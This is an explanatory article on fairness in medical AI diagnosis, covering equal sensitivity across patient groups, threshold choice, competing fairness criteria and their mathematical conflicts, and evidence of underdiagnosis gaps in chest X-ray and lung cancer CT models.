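# Fairness in medical AI diagnosis: equal sensitivity across patient groups and the case for accepting lower overall accuracy

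## How is a diagnostic system judged, and what does overall accuracy hide?

Fairness in medical AI diagnosis concerns whether a computer system detects disease equally well in different groups of patients. Such systems use scans, heart traces or medical records to estimate how likely each patient is to have a given disease. A system can do this well on average and still miss far more disease among poorer patients than among richer ones. One remedy is to require equal sensitivity, which means the system must detect the disease in the same share of sick patients in every group. This can lower overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, and people disagree about when that loss is worth accepting.

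Lung cancer screening is a convenient example. Lung cancer kills more adults worldwide than any other cancer, and screening programmes try to find it early by offering regular low-dose CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images made with less radiation than usual) to people at high risk, mostly older people who have smoked heavily. Large trials in the United States and in the Netherlands and Belgium found that screening reduces deaths. It also produces many scans for a limited number of radiologists. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* that developers have built software to share the work because of this shortage.

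### From scan to decision

The software is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "cancer" and "no cancer". Developers train it on thousands of scans from people whose later history they know. The program produces a number for each scan, and the training procedure compares that number with what happened to the patient and adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the settings. The program then gives each new scan a risk score between 0 and 1.

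Gaur and colleagues studied two models of this kind, both trained on scans from the American trial. Venkadesh21 scores nodules, small spots in the lung that are usually harmless but occasionally cancerous. Human readers mark each nodule, and an ensemble of 20 neural networks scores a block of tissue around it. When a scan had several nodules, the researchers used the highest score. Sybil processes the entire scan, without marked nodules, and estimates the patient's risk of lung cancer over each of the next six years.

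To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a person for further attention. With Venkadesh21, a threshold of 0.049 caught 90% of the cancers in the researchers' test set but cleared only about two-thirds of the scans without cancer. On the same scans, a threshold of 0.222 cleared 90% of those without cancer but caught only about 68% of the cancers. For Sybil, the thresholds that met those two 90% targets were 0.003 and 0.058, so a threshold means little apart from its model.

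### The measures

To judge a system, evaluators need to know who really had cancer, so they compare its decisions with a reference standard, the test or follow-up that they take as the truth. For lung cancer, this is usually a tissue sample examined under a microscope or, for people who did not have a biopsy, follow-up showing that the nodule did not change for a year or more. The comparison has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a person with cancer whom the system flags, and a false negative (FN), or missed cancer, is a person with cancer whom it does not flag. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a person without cancer whom the system flags, and a true negative (TN) is a person without cancer whom it does not flag.

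Some performance measures are calculated from these four counts, and others directly from the risk scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures, but six quantities are enough to follow the argument about fairness.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of people who have the disease | (TP + FN) / everyone |
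| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the system does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all people whom the system classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / everyone |
| AUROC | Probability that a random sick person gets a higher score than a random healthy one | Sick–healthy pairs in which the sick person scores higher / all such pairs |

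Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have cancer, which is what a patient with a worrying result wants to know. The two can differ greatly because positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence.

In February 2026 the American device regulator, the FDA (2026), published its clearance of eyonis LCS, a program that gives lung nodules a malignancy score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer, Median Technologies, set the threshold for flagging patients between 3 and 4 before testing the program on 1,147 patients, 342 of whom had cancer. Sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 80.25%. Those rates imply about 289 cancers found and 159 false alarms, so roughly 65% of the flagged patients had cancer. But the company had deliberately included a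 high proportion of patients with cancer so that it would have enough cases to count. If 2% of patients had cancer and both rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the flagged patients would have it.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change with the patients tested. Radiology Business' *AI-powered lung cancer screening support tool nabs FDA clearance* gives 93.3% sensitivity and 92.4% specificity for the same device, from the manufacturer's testing on a reference population for screening. The mix of patients probably explains part of the difference, since the company had also enriched the 1,147-patient test for nodule size and for nodules with spiky edges. Sensitivity is always measured on a particular set of patients, yet Das (2026), in *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI*, mapped 278 studies of AI for lung CT and found that only 28.4% included external validation, a test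 on patients from outside the setting in which the developers built the model.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the only performance measure in the table that needs no threshold. It measures only how well a system ranks patients. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; eyonis LCS scored 0.904. Van Calster and colleagues point out that good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but no woman would then reach the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

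### An invented example

Suppose that a programme screens 20,000 people for lung cancer, of whom 16,000 are better-off and 4,000 are poorer. The programme, the people and the numbers are invented, and they will serve throughout. In each group 2% have cancer, which makes 320 people and 80 people. (Real groups often differ in prevalence. Holding it equal keeps that complication out of the way.) The system applies one shared threshold to everybody, with these results:

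| | Better-off | Poorer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| People with cancer | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Cancers found (TP) | 288 | 56 | 344 |
| Cancers missed (FN) | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| False alarms (FP) | 1,568 | 196 | 1,764 |
| Healthy people not flagged (TN) | 14,112 | 3,724 | 17,836 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 22.2% | 16.3% |
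| Overall accuracy | 90% | 94.5% | 90.9% |

The sensitivity gap, the difference in sensitivity between the two groups, is 20 percentage points. The system misses one in ten cancers among better-off people and three in ten among poorer people. The poorer group makes up a fifth of the people screened but has 24 of the 56 missed cancers, or 43%. At the shared threshold, the system flags 6.3% of poorer people and 11.6% of better-off people, so poorer people are less likely to get a false alarm if they are healthy and more likely to be missed if they have cancer.

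None of this is visible in the overall accuracy of 90.9%. Breaking accuracy down by group is, if anything, more misleading, because the system is *more* accurate for the poorer group.

### What overall accuracy hides

A system that never flags anyone would classify all 19,600 healthy people correctly and all 400 people with cancer wrongly. Its overall accuracy would be 98%, seven points higher than the real system's, but it would find no cancer at all. The accuracy of such a system rises as the disease gets rarer. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) note in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that for a cancer affecting fewer than one person in a hundred, it would be more than 99% accurate.

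The reason lies in the arithmetic. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write overall accuracy as a weighted average:

overall accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Overall accuracy in the invented programme is 0.86 × 0.02 + 0.91 × 0.98 = 0.909, with 2% of the weight on sensitivity and 98% on specificity. Grunau and Linn work through an exercise test for heart disease with a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. Its overall accuracy is about 89% where 5% of patients have the disease, and 63% where 90% of them do. The test misses about four in ten people with the disease in both populations, but its overall accuracy is higher where the disease is rare. In screening, where few people have the disease, overall accuracy therefore mostly reflects the number of false alarms. Of the 1,820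 errors in the invented programme, 1,764 are false alarms and 56 are missed cancers.

A second problem is that the groups differ in size. The better-off are 80% of the people screened, so their results count for 80% of overall accuracy and, because prevalence is equal, 80% of total sensitivity. Suppose the system began missing all 80 cancers in the poorer group. Overall accuracy would slip from 90.9% to 90.6%, a change few people would notice in an annual report. Total sensitivity would fall further, from 86% to 72%, but a reader who saw only the 72% could not tell that only the poorer group was affected. Real test sets can be more lopsided. White participants supplied 93% of the 5,911 scans on which Gaur and colleagues tested their models, and Black participants supplied 3%.

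### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of harm

Overall accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, though hardly any doctor or patient would consider them equally serious. Someone whose cancer the system misses may go home reassured while the tumour grows until the next yearly scan or the first symptoms. The review *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Precision Lung Cancer Care* observes that early detection substantially improves survival. A single false alarm rarely does as much harm as a missed cancer, and often does much less. Under one international screening protocol, a moderate risk score leads to another scan after three months instead of after a year or two. Some false alarms lead to unneeded procedures and weeks of fear, and because there are so many false alarms, they also take up radiologists' time.

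Choosing the threshold requires this judgement. If both errors were equally bad, it would make sense to flag a person only when cancer was more likely than not, a threshold of 50%, which would flag almost nobody in a screening population. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about harms and benefits. The 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needs. When clinicians in different countries were asked what range was reasonable, their answers ran from 5% to 40%, so the profession does not agree on how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one.

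The type of error matters for fairness too. In *Bias and Fairness*, a set of teaching notes for medical students, Yao, Chae and Yatskar say that a claim of bias is incomplete until it names a patient characteristic and a definition of harm. In the invented programme, the definition of harm determines which group the system is biased against. If harm means any error, the system is biased against the better-off group, which has an error rate of 10% against 5.5% for the poorer group. If it means a false alarm, the better-off group again does worse, at 10% against 5%. If it means a missed cancer, the poorer group does much worse, at 30% against 10%. The claim that missed cancers are the harm that should count needs a separate argument.

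Researchers most often compare patients by race, sex, age, income or type of insurance, and education. Gaur and colleagues used race, sex, age and education, along with height, weight and body mass index. Insurance and education are partly stand-ins for income, because hospital records and trial questionnaires include them but may not include income.

Checking patient characteristics one at a time can miss a failure that affects people with a particular combination of them. Yao and colleagues give an extreme example, with patients who are either "blue" or "green" and either male or female, in equal numbers. The tool catches the disease in every blue man and every green woman who has it, and in nobody else. Its sensitivity is 50% for men, women, blue patients and green patients alike, so checking by sex or by colour alone would miss that it is zero for blue women and green men. Evaluators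 of clinical AI give such combinations less attention than single characteristics, according to *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, an account of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*. One practical obstacle is small sample size. The test set that Gaur and colleagues used contained 530 scans with cancer from White participants and 28 from Black participants, and splitting those 28 by sex and then by education would leave only a handful in each group.

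## Why ask for equal sensitivity rather than another kind of equality?

Whether the invented programme is fair to poorer people depends on which measure of performance ought to be equal in both groups.

The proposal to equalise sensitivity began with lending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. They called this condition equal opportunity, and it places no requirement on how a lender treats people who would default. For a diagnostic system it becomes:

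P(flagged given sick, group) is the same for every group

P stands for probability, so the system must be equally likely to flag a sick person in every group. Hardt and colleagues had in mind an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Lung cancer doesn't fit that description, but sick people have the strongest claim to follow-up care, just as reliable borrowers have the strongest claim to a loan. In criminal justice, where a high risk score can lead to detention, critics have worried more about people the score wrongly marks as dangerous.

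### The rival criteria

*What is Fair?* (2024), a review of machine learning for health, covers definitions of fairness that compare groups, compare individuals, or are based on causes. Equal sensitivity compares groups, as do its five main alternatives of this type. The table gives the quantity that each criterion equalises, calculated separately within each group, and its value in the invented programme.

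| Criterion | Must be the same in every group | Better-off | Poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity (equal opportunity) | P(flagged given sick) | 90% | 70% |
| Equalised odds | P(flagged given sick) and P(flagged given healthy) | 90% and 10% | 70% and 5% |
| Equal flagging rates (demographic parity) | P(flagged) | 11.6% | 6.3% |
| Equal predictive value (predictive parity) | P(sick given flagged) | 15.5% | 22.2% |
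| Calibration within groups | P(sick given score s) = s, for every score s | Needs the scores | Needs the scores |
| Equal accuracy | P(classified correctly) | 90% | 94.5% |

Each of these criteria gives the wrong result in some medical cases. Requiring equal flagging rates fails when a disease is more common in one group. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FairMedFM*, a set of fairness tests for medical imaging models, give the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that differs in frequency between men and women. A perfect system would flag one sex more often and so break the rule. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bad system can also pass. Suppose the lung programme flagged 11.6% of poorer people by lottery, the same share it flags among better-off people. It would flag 464 poorer people and find about 9 of their 80 cancers.

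A system can be equally accurate for all groups and still be very inaccurate. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, adapted a general model to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. By giving small ethnic groups more influence during training, they cut the largest accuracy gap between groups from 3.80 percentage points to 1.17. But overall accuracy was 53.15% on a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss would be right half the time. Equal accuracy can also hide different kinds of error. If two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, a system that misses 50 sick people in one group and raises 50 false alarms in the other, with no other errors, is 95% accurate in both.

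The invented programme serves poorer people better if judged by predictive value, because those who are flagged are more likely to have cancer. The system could equalise predictive value at 15.5% in both groups by flagging only 116 poorer people, 18 of them with cancer, but it would then miss 62 of the 80 cancers among poorer people.

Calibration is harder to give up. Of the people given a score of 5%, five in a hundred should be sick, whichever group they come from. Otherwise, the same threshold corresponds to different risks in different groups. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* with a diabetes model that uses age and body mass index but not race. Asian Americans have more diabetes than White Americans of similar age and build, so the model underestimates their risk. A nominal screening threshold of 1.5% therefore corresponds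 to an actual risk of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

Yet a calibrated score can be useless. In an earlier paper of the same title, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a lender who scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The scores can be correct on average and still shut out creditworthy people who live in low-scoring neighbourhoods. Similarly, the lung programme could give every poorer person a score of 2%. This score would be calibrated, because exactly 2% of them have cancer, but with any threshold above 2% the system would miss all 80 cases.

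Equalised odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, is the closest alternative, since it requires equal false alarm rates as well as equal sensitivity. Suppose engineers improve the lung system until it finds 72 of the 80 cancers among poorer people, while still raising false alarms for only 5% of healthy poorer people. Sensitivity is now 90% in both groups, but the system violates equalised odds because healthy better-off people have a false alarm rate of 10%. The operators could satisfy the criterion by giving another 196 healthy poorer people a false alarm, which would help nobody.

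A diagnostic system can have equal sensitivity across groups and still be useless. A system that flags everyone has 100% sensitivity in every group. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, note that replacing a model's predictions with coin tosses would also remove any gap. Equal sensitivity therefore has to come with a minimum standard of performance for each group and some protection against levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off.

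### The argument for equal sensitivity

The argument for equal sensitivity is that a diagnostic test exists to help people who have the disease, and its worst error is to miss them. The chance that it misses someone who has the disease should therefore not depend on that person's group.

The claim about purpose is mostly right, since nobody would screen a population that had no cancer. But 19,600 of the 20,000 people in the invented programme are healthy, and screening burdens them too. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues list the price of the scan, time away from work, and the stress of screening and false positives. In defence of the premise, nobody knows before the scan whether they are sick, so everyone who attends has an interest in the system's sensitivity, though they also have an interest in its specificity.

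Overdiagnosis is a more awkward problem. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a patient who learns of one may have unnecessary surgery. If such tumours are more common in one group, equal sensitivity for all cancers does not guarantee equal sensitivity for the harmful ones. One response is to predict the benefit of screening instead of the presence of disease, and researchers have built a lung screening model that estimates the years of life a person would gain. But Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy than White Americans, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and geography. Coots and colleagues warn that such a model's estimates may reflect those conditions instead of the benefit of screening. Black patients could then be offered screening less often because of their lower life expectancy.

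How much worse is a miss than a false alarm? Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold from the answer. Let r be a person's risk of disease. Let B be the benefit of flagging a sick person instead of missing them, and C the harm of flagging a healthy person instead of leaving them alone. Flagging is worthwhile when its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm:

r × B ≥ (1 − r) × C, which is the same as r ≥ C / (B + C)

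If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. So anyone who sets a threshold below 50% on these grounds already treats a miss as worse than a false alarm.

That claim is about one miss and one false alarm, but the invented programme has 56 misses and 1,764 false alarms. If one miss does as much harm as 49 false alarms, the 56 misses do as much harm as 2,744 false alarms, so misses are the larger problem. If the ratio is 9 to 1, the misses do as much harm as 504 false alarms, so false alarms are the larger problem.

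The ratio depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A needle biopsy of the lung can cause pain and complications, and surgery can cause worse harm. Coots and colleagues also discuss an obstetric tool whose false positives can lead to injury. It estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will succeed if she tries for a vaginal birth instead of having another caesarean. Success means a faster recovery and less risk of infection and haemorrhage, but a woman whom the tool wrongly encourages may suffer avoidable complications during delivery. Equal sensitivity would ensure that women who would succeed are equally likely to be encouraged in every group, but it could still leave one group with many more failed attempts than another. Equalised odds, or a separate limit on false positives, is the better standard here.

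Even where both premises hold, the conclusion also requires a premise about justice, that two people with the same disease have an equal claim to have it found. Without it, a hospital most concerned with misses could simply minimise their total number, and the easiest way to do that might be to improve the system for the better-off 80%.

In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018), Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues made an early case that principles of distributive justice should guide how developers design, deploy and evaluate medical models. They described ways to pursue equal patient outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation of resources, and advised clinicians on when to prioritise each. Equal sensitivity is a form of equal performance. It does not guarantee equal outcomes, because a system could find 90% of cancers in both groups while poorer patients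 waited longer for surgery and died more often. Equal allocation is closer to equal flagging rates, and it makes most sense when the resource is useful to nearly everyone, as a place in a support programme might be and a biopsy is not.

It is also unclear where sensitivity should be measured. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that a patient has a complaint only if the final diagnosis is unfair, not merely the algorithm's output. They discuss an algorithm that estimates knee pain from X-rays. The usual grading scale, developed in a White British population in the 1960s, accounts for little of the extra pain that Black and poorer American patients report. The algorithm, trained on a more diverse group, accounts for much more of it. Grote and Keeling suppose that it is also more accurate for Black patients than for White ones, and they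 defend its use as long as doctors and algorithm together reach fair diagnoses. If they are right, the whole diagnostic process, including the radiologist, should be equally sensitive across groups. Doctors could make an unequal algorithm acceptable by reliably catching what it missed. They could also introduce unfairness by overruling an equal algorithm more often for one group.

### Why a system cannot satisfy every criterion

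It would be convenient to demand all six equalities. When prevalence differs between groups, simple arithmetic rules this out. Call prevalence p, sensitivity TPR (true positive rate), the false alarm rate FPR (false positive rate) and positive predictive value PPV. Among N people:

- true positives = TPR × p × N
- false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

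FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It implies that two groups with different values of p and the same PPV cannot have both the same FPR and the same TPR, unless the system makes no false alarms.

If a system has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate in two groups of 10,000 people, it satisfies equalised odds. In the group with 1% prevalence, it finds 90 of 100 cancers and raises 990 false alarms, so its predictive value is about 8%. In the group with 4% prevalence, it finds 360 of 400 cancers and raises 960 false alarms, so its predictive value is about 27%. A flagged patient in the second group is more than three times as likely to have cancer as one in the first, although the error rates are identical. To reach 27% in the low-prevalence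 group at the same sensitivity, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate there from 10% to 2.4%.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart, an imperfect score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates.

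Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They required calibration within groups, the same average score for sick people in every group, and the same average score for healthy people in every group. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y that of sick people. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its prevalence:

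(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Two groups with different prevalence can share x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, meeting all the conditions requires equal prevalence. Loosening the conditions slightly does not help much, because nearly meeting them still requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Either the test's estimates are skewed for at least one sex, or average scores differ between the sexes among carriers or among non-carriers.

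The result is less damaging to equal sensitivity than to equalised odds. Under Chouldechova's equation, two groups can have the same sensitivity and the same predictive value if their false alarm rates differ. In practice, that may require a much better system for the group with lower prevalence, as the drop from 10% to 2.4% suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues propose looking for scores that keep calibration and balance only the more harmful type of error, though they leave open when this is possible. When missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm, their proposal is close to asking for equal sensitivity. The conflict does not arise in the invented programme, because prevalence is 2% in both groups.

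### The objection from the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to using any error rate as a standard of fairness. In their view, a fair system estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone, so that people at equal risk are treated equally. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Fairness, on this view, concerns people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, while an error rate also averages over people far from it.

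In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a model that takes account of race, with a shared threshold of 1.5%, would flag 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it. The rates differ because a larger share of Asian Americans had a risk above 1.5%. Equalising them by changing the thresholds would mean screening some White Americans for whom the test is not worth the trouble, or failing to screen some Asian Americans for whom it is. The researchers prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, a policy that maximises benefit will produce unequal flagging rates and unequal false alarm rates. Coots and colleagues extend the argument to missed cancers in lung screening, where equal miss rates would require different thresholds for different ethnic groups.

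The same reading could apply to the invented programme. Among people the system does not flag, 0.64% of the poorer group and 0.23% of the better-off group have cancer. Among those it flags, the figures are 22.2% and 15.5%. Accurate risk estimates and a shared threshold of 2% could produce these results. In that case, the system would have treated poorer and better-off people at the same risk alike, and the sensitivity gap would still exist. Lowering the threshold for poorer people would then send some of them for follow-up that was, on average, bad for them.

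This is a good objection to treating a sensitivity gap as proof of discrimination, but a much weaker reason to ignore one. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves explain that uninformative data push risk estimates towards the group's average. Suppose that a poorer patient has cancer but her scan is blurred, so the system gives her a risk of 1%. It has applied the same threshold to her as to everyone else, but on worse evidence. The lender who looks only at neighbourhoods also applies one threshold to everybody, and Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can cause the same harm by leaving out important predictors.

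The case for a shared threshold also assumes that a given error does the same harm to everyone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm could justify different thresholds. Suppose a miss does twice as much harm to a poorer person because she is less likely to come back for another scan. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm for other people, it does 98 times as much for her, and her threshold falls from 2% to about 1%.

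Hardt and colleagues defend their criterion partly by the incentives it creates. If a hospital must reach the same sensitivity in every group, poor predictions for one group give it a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that better data may not close a gap in error rates when prevalence differs. Their objection doesn't apply to the invented programme, where prevalence is equal. There, either the scores are too low for poorer people or the scans separate sick from healthy differently in the two groups, and both possibilities deserve investigation.

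Sensitivity figures cannot show whether a gap between groups is unfair. Hardt and colleagues prove that identical statistics on groups, outcomes and predictions can arise from situations with different causes, some of which look fair and some of which do not. Ferrante and Echeveste add that a gap may exist because the disease is harder to see in some patients, for human readers as well as for software. Equal sensitivity can also mislead, because people with poor access to care tend to arrive with more advanced disease, which is often easier to detect. A system that is worse at finding their early tumours may still show equal sensitivity overall. Ferrante and Echeveste therefore recommend recording how far the disease has progressed wherever possible, not just whether it is present.

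## Do current systems miss more disease in some groups?

Many current systems miss more disease in some groups than in others, but the size of the gap depends on the disease, the hospital and the threshold. In small groups, the estimate is often so uncertain that the true gap could be very large or close to zero. Researchers have studied chest X-rays most, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them along with each patient's age and sex, and sometimes race and insurance.

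### Chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used 707,626 images from three American collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health. They trained neural networks on each collection and on all three together. The networks received only the images, without the patient's race, sex, age or insurance. For each image, a network scored a list of conditions and the label "no finding", which means none of them is present.

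The researchers focused on the label "no finding", so a false positive is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy, the reverse of the usual meaning. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients misclassified in this way. The researchers used the same threshold for all patients.

In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was usually higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The comparisons by race and insurance leave out about 100,000 X-rays because the researchers had that information only for Boston patients who had been admitted to intensive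 care at some point.

Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford data and in the combined data, but in the NIH data the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. This may be partly because the NIH test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits only people with illnesses that its doctors are studying.

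The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false positives, in which the network reports disease in a healthy patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that a network that was simply erratic for some groups would make both errors more often. They concluded that the networks were selectively classifying under-served patients as healthy. Another explanation is possible, and a later dispute centred on it.

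Newer systems such as CheXzero, a vision-language model, learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without any disease labels. In theory, this leaves less room for them to inherit the biases of human labelling. Users check for a condition by entering a text prompt. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions, and matched or outperformed the radiologists. But its sensitivity gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs, especially between White men and Black women.

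The comparison with radiologists is valuable, but its p-values, some as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, make the results look far more certain than they are. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which could not produce so small a value from 666 images, so they probably ran it on 1,000 random resamples of those images. Drawing more resamples makes such a p-value smaller without adding any patients.

On the much larger Boston collection, Yang and colleagues again found more underdiagnosis among women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. Among women, underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The researchers also tested 48 kinds of finding in a Spanish collection. The sensitivity gap between men and women was more than 5 points for 31 of them. The largest gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which had 102 images. The gap between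 patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was more than 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, it was 100 points. The model found every tube in one age group and none in the other, probably because one of the groups had very few such images.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's ability to recognise demographic groups contributes to these gaps. On 480 X-rays, a simple classifier attached to the model could identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than guessing. However, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that information can be present inside a network without affecting its diagnosis, so extracting race from a model does not show that the model uses it to diagnose.

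### Lung cancer on CT scans

The most detailed evidence on lung cancer screening comes from Gaur and colleagues, who tested the Venkadesh21 and Sybil models on 5,911 scans. The table shows each model's results by race and sex, with its threshold set so that it cleared 90% of all scans without cancer. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far the true value could lie from the measured one.

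| Model | Group | AUROC | Sensitivity at 90% overall specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh21 | White | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) |
| Venkadesh21 | Black | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 0.39 (0.23–0.59) |
| Venkadesh21 | Women | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.71 (0.65–0.76) |
| Venkadesh21 | Men | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| Sybil | White | 0.84 (0.83–0.86) | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) |
| Sybil | Black | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 0.43 (0.24–0.63) |
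| Sybil | Women | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) |
| Sybil | Men | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) |

The largest gap is between White and Black participants under the Venkadesh21 model. The model flagged about 11 of the 28 cancer scans from Black participants, a sensitivity of 0.39. Five more detections would have raised it to 0.57. The gap also depends on the threshold. At the lower threshold that caught 90% of all cancers, sensitivity was 0.82 for Black and 0.90 for White participants, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in AUROC was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

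The difference in Sybil's performance between women and men is based on far more data, with 244 cancer scans from women and 337 from men. The model worked better for women even though men supplied 58% of the test scans and a similar share of the training data, which goes against the common assumption that models work best for the group with the most data. Other researchers had found no such difference when they tested Sybil on another part of the same trial and on patients from two American hospitals. The gaps between education groups were in false alarms, not in sensitivity.

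Gaur and colleagues checked in two stages whether confounders, such as more lung damage from smoking in one group, could explain the gaps:

1. They compared the groups on smoking, work history, earlier illnesses and the features of the nodules, and picked the ten factors whose frequency differed most between the groups.
2. For each factor, they split the scans into those from people with it and those from people without it, and measured the gap again in each half.

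If the gap persisted in either half, they concluded that the factor did not explain it. If the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant in both halves, they considered the factor a possible explanation and asked whether it had a real clinical connection with lung cancer.

For example, the researchers tested whether high blood pressure explained the racial gap. In the trial, 54% of Black participants and 33% of White participants had been diagnosed with it. Among people without high blood pressure, Venkadesh21 performed about as well for Black participants as for White ones (AUROC 0.93 and 0.90). Among people with it, the AUROC was 0.73 for Black participants and 0.87 for White participants, and sensitivity was 0.19 and 0.65, respectively. Because the gap persisted among people with high blood pressure, the researchers ruled the condition out as the explanation. After finding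 similar results for other factors, they judged the racial gap unfair.

That judgement rests on only 28 scans. Sixteen of them came from people with high blood pressure, and the model found three of those 16 cancers, a sensitivity of 0.19 with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.40. The researchers could check only one factor at a time, and they had too few scans from Black participants to tell whether the two groups had different kinds or sizes of nodule. The results are a good reason to test the model on many more Black patients before using it, but the true gap could be much smaller than 30 points.

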